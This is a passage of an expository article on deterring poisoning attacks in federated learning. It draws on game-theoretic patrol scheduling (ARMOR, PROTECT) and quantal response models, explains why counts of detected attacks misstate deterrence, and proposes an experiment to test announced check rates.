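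Stubborn attackers reduce the value of warnings in a simple way. For the server that can check only half the rounds, warnings were worth 0.18 per round. If a share v of attackers ignores every warning, the gain shrinks to

0.18 × (1 − v)

If 60% of attackers ignore the warnings, the gain is 0.07. The server is no worse off than without warnings, because those attackers would have attacked anyway. But the experiment was a laboratory game with small stakes, and people who risk dismissal or prosecution may be more cautious than volunteers.

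### Randomised patrols at an airport and in a port

Security agencies have used the theory of commitment to schedule real patrols. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) describe the program in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*.

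The police supply estimates of what an attack on each target would be worth to them and to several possible types of attacker. ARMOR treats patrol scheduling as a Stackelberg game with the police as leader. It calculates the best probability for each patrol option, then uses those probabilities to draw a random schedule. A server could use the same calculation to choose which rounds or clients to check.

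PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using in the port of Boston in 2011, schedules boat patrols around ferries, terminals and other targets. In *PROTECT* (2012), Shieh, An and colleagues explain that they dropped the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker. They used a quantal response model, in which better options are more likely but mistakes are always possible. If an attack offers an expected gain g and staying away offers zero, the chance of an attack is

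1 / (1 + e^(−λg))

λ measures how accurately the attacker judges the options. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random with equal odds, and as λ grows the attacker becomes closer to perfectly rational. The table uses λ = 10, an illustrative value, for the running example.

| Announced rate | Chance of an attack | Server's payoff | Payoff with a perfectly rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 48% | −0.24 | −0.10 |
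| 95% | 33% | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| 100% | 27% | −0.17 | −0.12 |

When the attacker is prone to error, the server does best by checking every round, because an attacker who would lose only 0.01 on average can hardly tell that attacking is a bad idea. A penalty helps even more. With checks every round and an expected fine of 0.4, the chance of an attack falls below 1%.

### Why the patrol results don't measure deterrence

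Neither system has a record of prevented attacks. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with simpler random ones in simulations and collected security staff's opinions. The Coast Guard compared patrols before and after PROTECT and had a team play attackers. These methods can show that schedules became less predictable or that a port looked harder to attack, but they can't show that anyone decided against an attack.

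Counting attacks wouldn't show whether random patrols work. Suppose an airport is attacked once every 20 years on average, and random patrols halve that rate. The chance of five years without an attack is 78% without the patrols and 88% with them, so five quiet years would be almost no evidence that the patrols work.

Servers may also fail to notice an attack. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) points out that malicious clients conceal their intent until an attack succeeds, and that servers rarely know how many malicious clients there are or when they will act. A fall in detected attacks can therefore be misleading. If attackers poison 20 rounds and the server detects 90% of them, it records 18 attacks. If an announcement leads the same attackers to poison 20 rounds with methods that are harder to detect, and the server detects half, it records 10. The operator would report a 44% reduction even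 though no attacker had been deterred.

### An experiment that would test an announcement

An operator could avoid this problem by recruiting people to play attackers, as the Coast Guard did, but letting them choose whether to attack. Each participant would control one client in a separate simulated federation, with programs acting as the honest clients. Participants would earn money for a successful poisoning and pay a set price for each attempt, in the same proportions as in the running example. The organisers would know who had attacked and when.

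The server would check 85% of rounds for everyone, but only half the participants, chosen at random, would know the rate. A third group could know the rate and also see proof that the server had run each check it promised. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs for this, a cryptographic method that lets the server show it ran the defence correctly without revealing the data involved. Comparing the third group with the group that knew only the rate would show how much of the benefit of an announcement depends on proof.

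Such an experiment is feasible. If 20% of participants who saw no announcement attacked, and an announcement halved that share, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The participants would be volunteers playing for small sums, so the result would apply more to curious phone owners than to a hospital employee with a grudge.
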